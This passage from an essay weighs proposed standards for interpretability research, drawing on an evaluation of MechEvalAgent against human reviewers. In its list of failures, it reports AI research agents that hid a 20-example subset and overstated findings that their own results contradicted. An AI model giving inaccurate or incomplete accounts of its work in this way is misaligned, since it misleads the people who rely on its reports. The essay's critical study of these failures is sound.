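MechEvalAgent found 86% of the 138 issues, and the human reviewers found 63%. Most of the additional issues the system found concerned reproducibility or generalisation, which take people a long time to check. The reviewers took 2.2 hours per piece on average. The system usually took less than half an hour for the AI-generated work and about an hour for the rest.

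The count of 51 probably includes some false alarms. MechEvalAgent ran three times, and an item failed if any run failed it. If each run wrongly failed a sound item 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the three would do so 14% of the time. Some disagreements were about interpretation, such as whether repeated blocks of code are redundant. But when the reviewers looked at the results of one run, their average agreement with its judgements was above 4.7 out of 5.

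More than 90% of the pieces had at least one failure in reproducibility. This isn't an estimate for published research, since AI agents wrote two thirds of the sample. But the individual failures show what kinds of error a guide could prevent:

- An AI agent studying how a model predicts acronyms calculated its main correlation on only the first 20 examples, without reporting this. The correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.72 on the full dataset.
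- Another agent wrote that its results strongly supported a circuit for IOI, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance.
- A third claimed to have found the circuit for recognising unanswerable questions. Ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components.
- In one human-written project, the code for two of the reported experiments was missing.

More advice on patching would not have prevented most of these problems. The third agent ran the right control, then drew a conclusion that contradicted the result. A reporting rule would have helped with the missing code and the 20 examples, and a second reader would have helped with the other two problems.

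The AI reviewer's agreement with the human reviewers fell from above 80% to about 45% when it couldn't run code, partly because it marked too many items as failed. Even when it could run code, it missed some problems that the human reviewers caught. For example, in a study of multilingual prompts, one human reviewer noticed that a score reported for a neuron came from the translation task alone instead of the average over all tasks.

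Experienced researchers can also disagree about results that reproduce. Lan and colleagues open their proposal with a dispute over how small networks perform the group operations they learn. A group operation is a rule for combining two elements into a third, such as adding hours on a clock. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda published one account in 2023. In 2024, Stander and colleagues published a conflicting one based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of elements, such as the even and odd hours.

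The two accounts were each partly right, and in 2025 a third team combined them in one framework. Inexperience doesn't explain the conflict, because Nanda co-wrote the 2023 paper. Shared methods might have exposed the problem sooner, but ordinary research resolved the dispute without a formal standard, and this is only one case.

### Whether the field should have standards

Lan and colleagues reply to several objections to their proposed guidelines. One objection is that practical success is enough, since a method that steers a model well evidently works. They answer that someone has to define "well" and check that the benchmark resembles real use.

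Another objection is that the field is too young or changing too fast for standards. Proponents of standards reply that early drafts would bring disagreements into the open, and that the literature will be harder to organise later. They also expect general methods such as activation patching to last, just as good programming habits have outlasted particular tools.

That reply is only partly convincing. Researchers still use patching, but some of the advice about it has become outdated, and some of Anthropic's advice on training autoencoders did so within months. Guidance on what to report should stay useful longer than guidance on what to choose.

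The same distinction helps with the worry that standards would be restrictive. Lan and colleagues promise to drop any rule that turns out to be arbitrary, but in their example audit, they prefer logit difference to probability. A rule requiring logit difference everywhere would have been a poor fit for *Ablate and Rescue*, because the model in that study rarely gave the right answer. A rule requiring researchers to name and explain their measure would have caused no difficulty.

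Critics also argue that some judgements, such as whether steering works well, are too subjective for a standard. Lan and colleagues would ask for tests that resemble real use and mark claims without such tests as largely uncertain. They don't want a universal threshold, so the community would still decide what is good enough, as Collins would expect.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the related argument that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Its example is a hypothetical translation model trained on data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the translation masculine could represent either "doctor" or "male", and only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. No example from that data can distinguish the two, but a sentence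 about a man who isn't a doctor would. Testing cases where rival explanations disagree is a short rule that a newcomer can apply without knowing much about patching.

Support for standards is less broad than these papers might suggest, because Fazl Barez is an author of this paper, the survey and the proposal by Lan and colleagues.

The opposite worry is that a checklist will make weak studies look sound. Suppose half of all studies are sound, and all the sound ones pass the checklist, along with 60% of the unsound ones. A study that fails is then certainly unsound, but one that passes has only a 62.5% chance of being sound. Bai and colleagues accept this asymmetry for their own system. Lan and colleagues warn against a false sense of rigour and want guidelines to be one consideration among many. GRADE, a medical framework they cite as a precedent, rates how certain the evidence is, which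 is safer than just marking a study as passed.

A checklist can also narrow what a reviewer looks for. Bai and colleagues report anecdotally that MechEvalAgent seemed to find more issues without its checklist. They kept the checklist because it made results comparable between reviewers.
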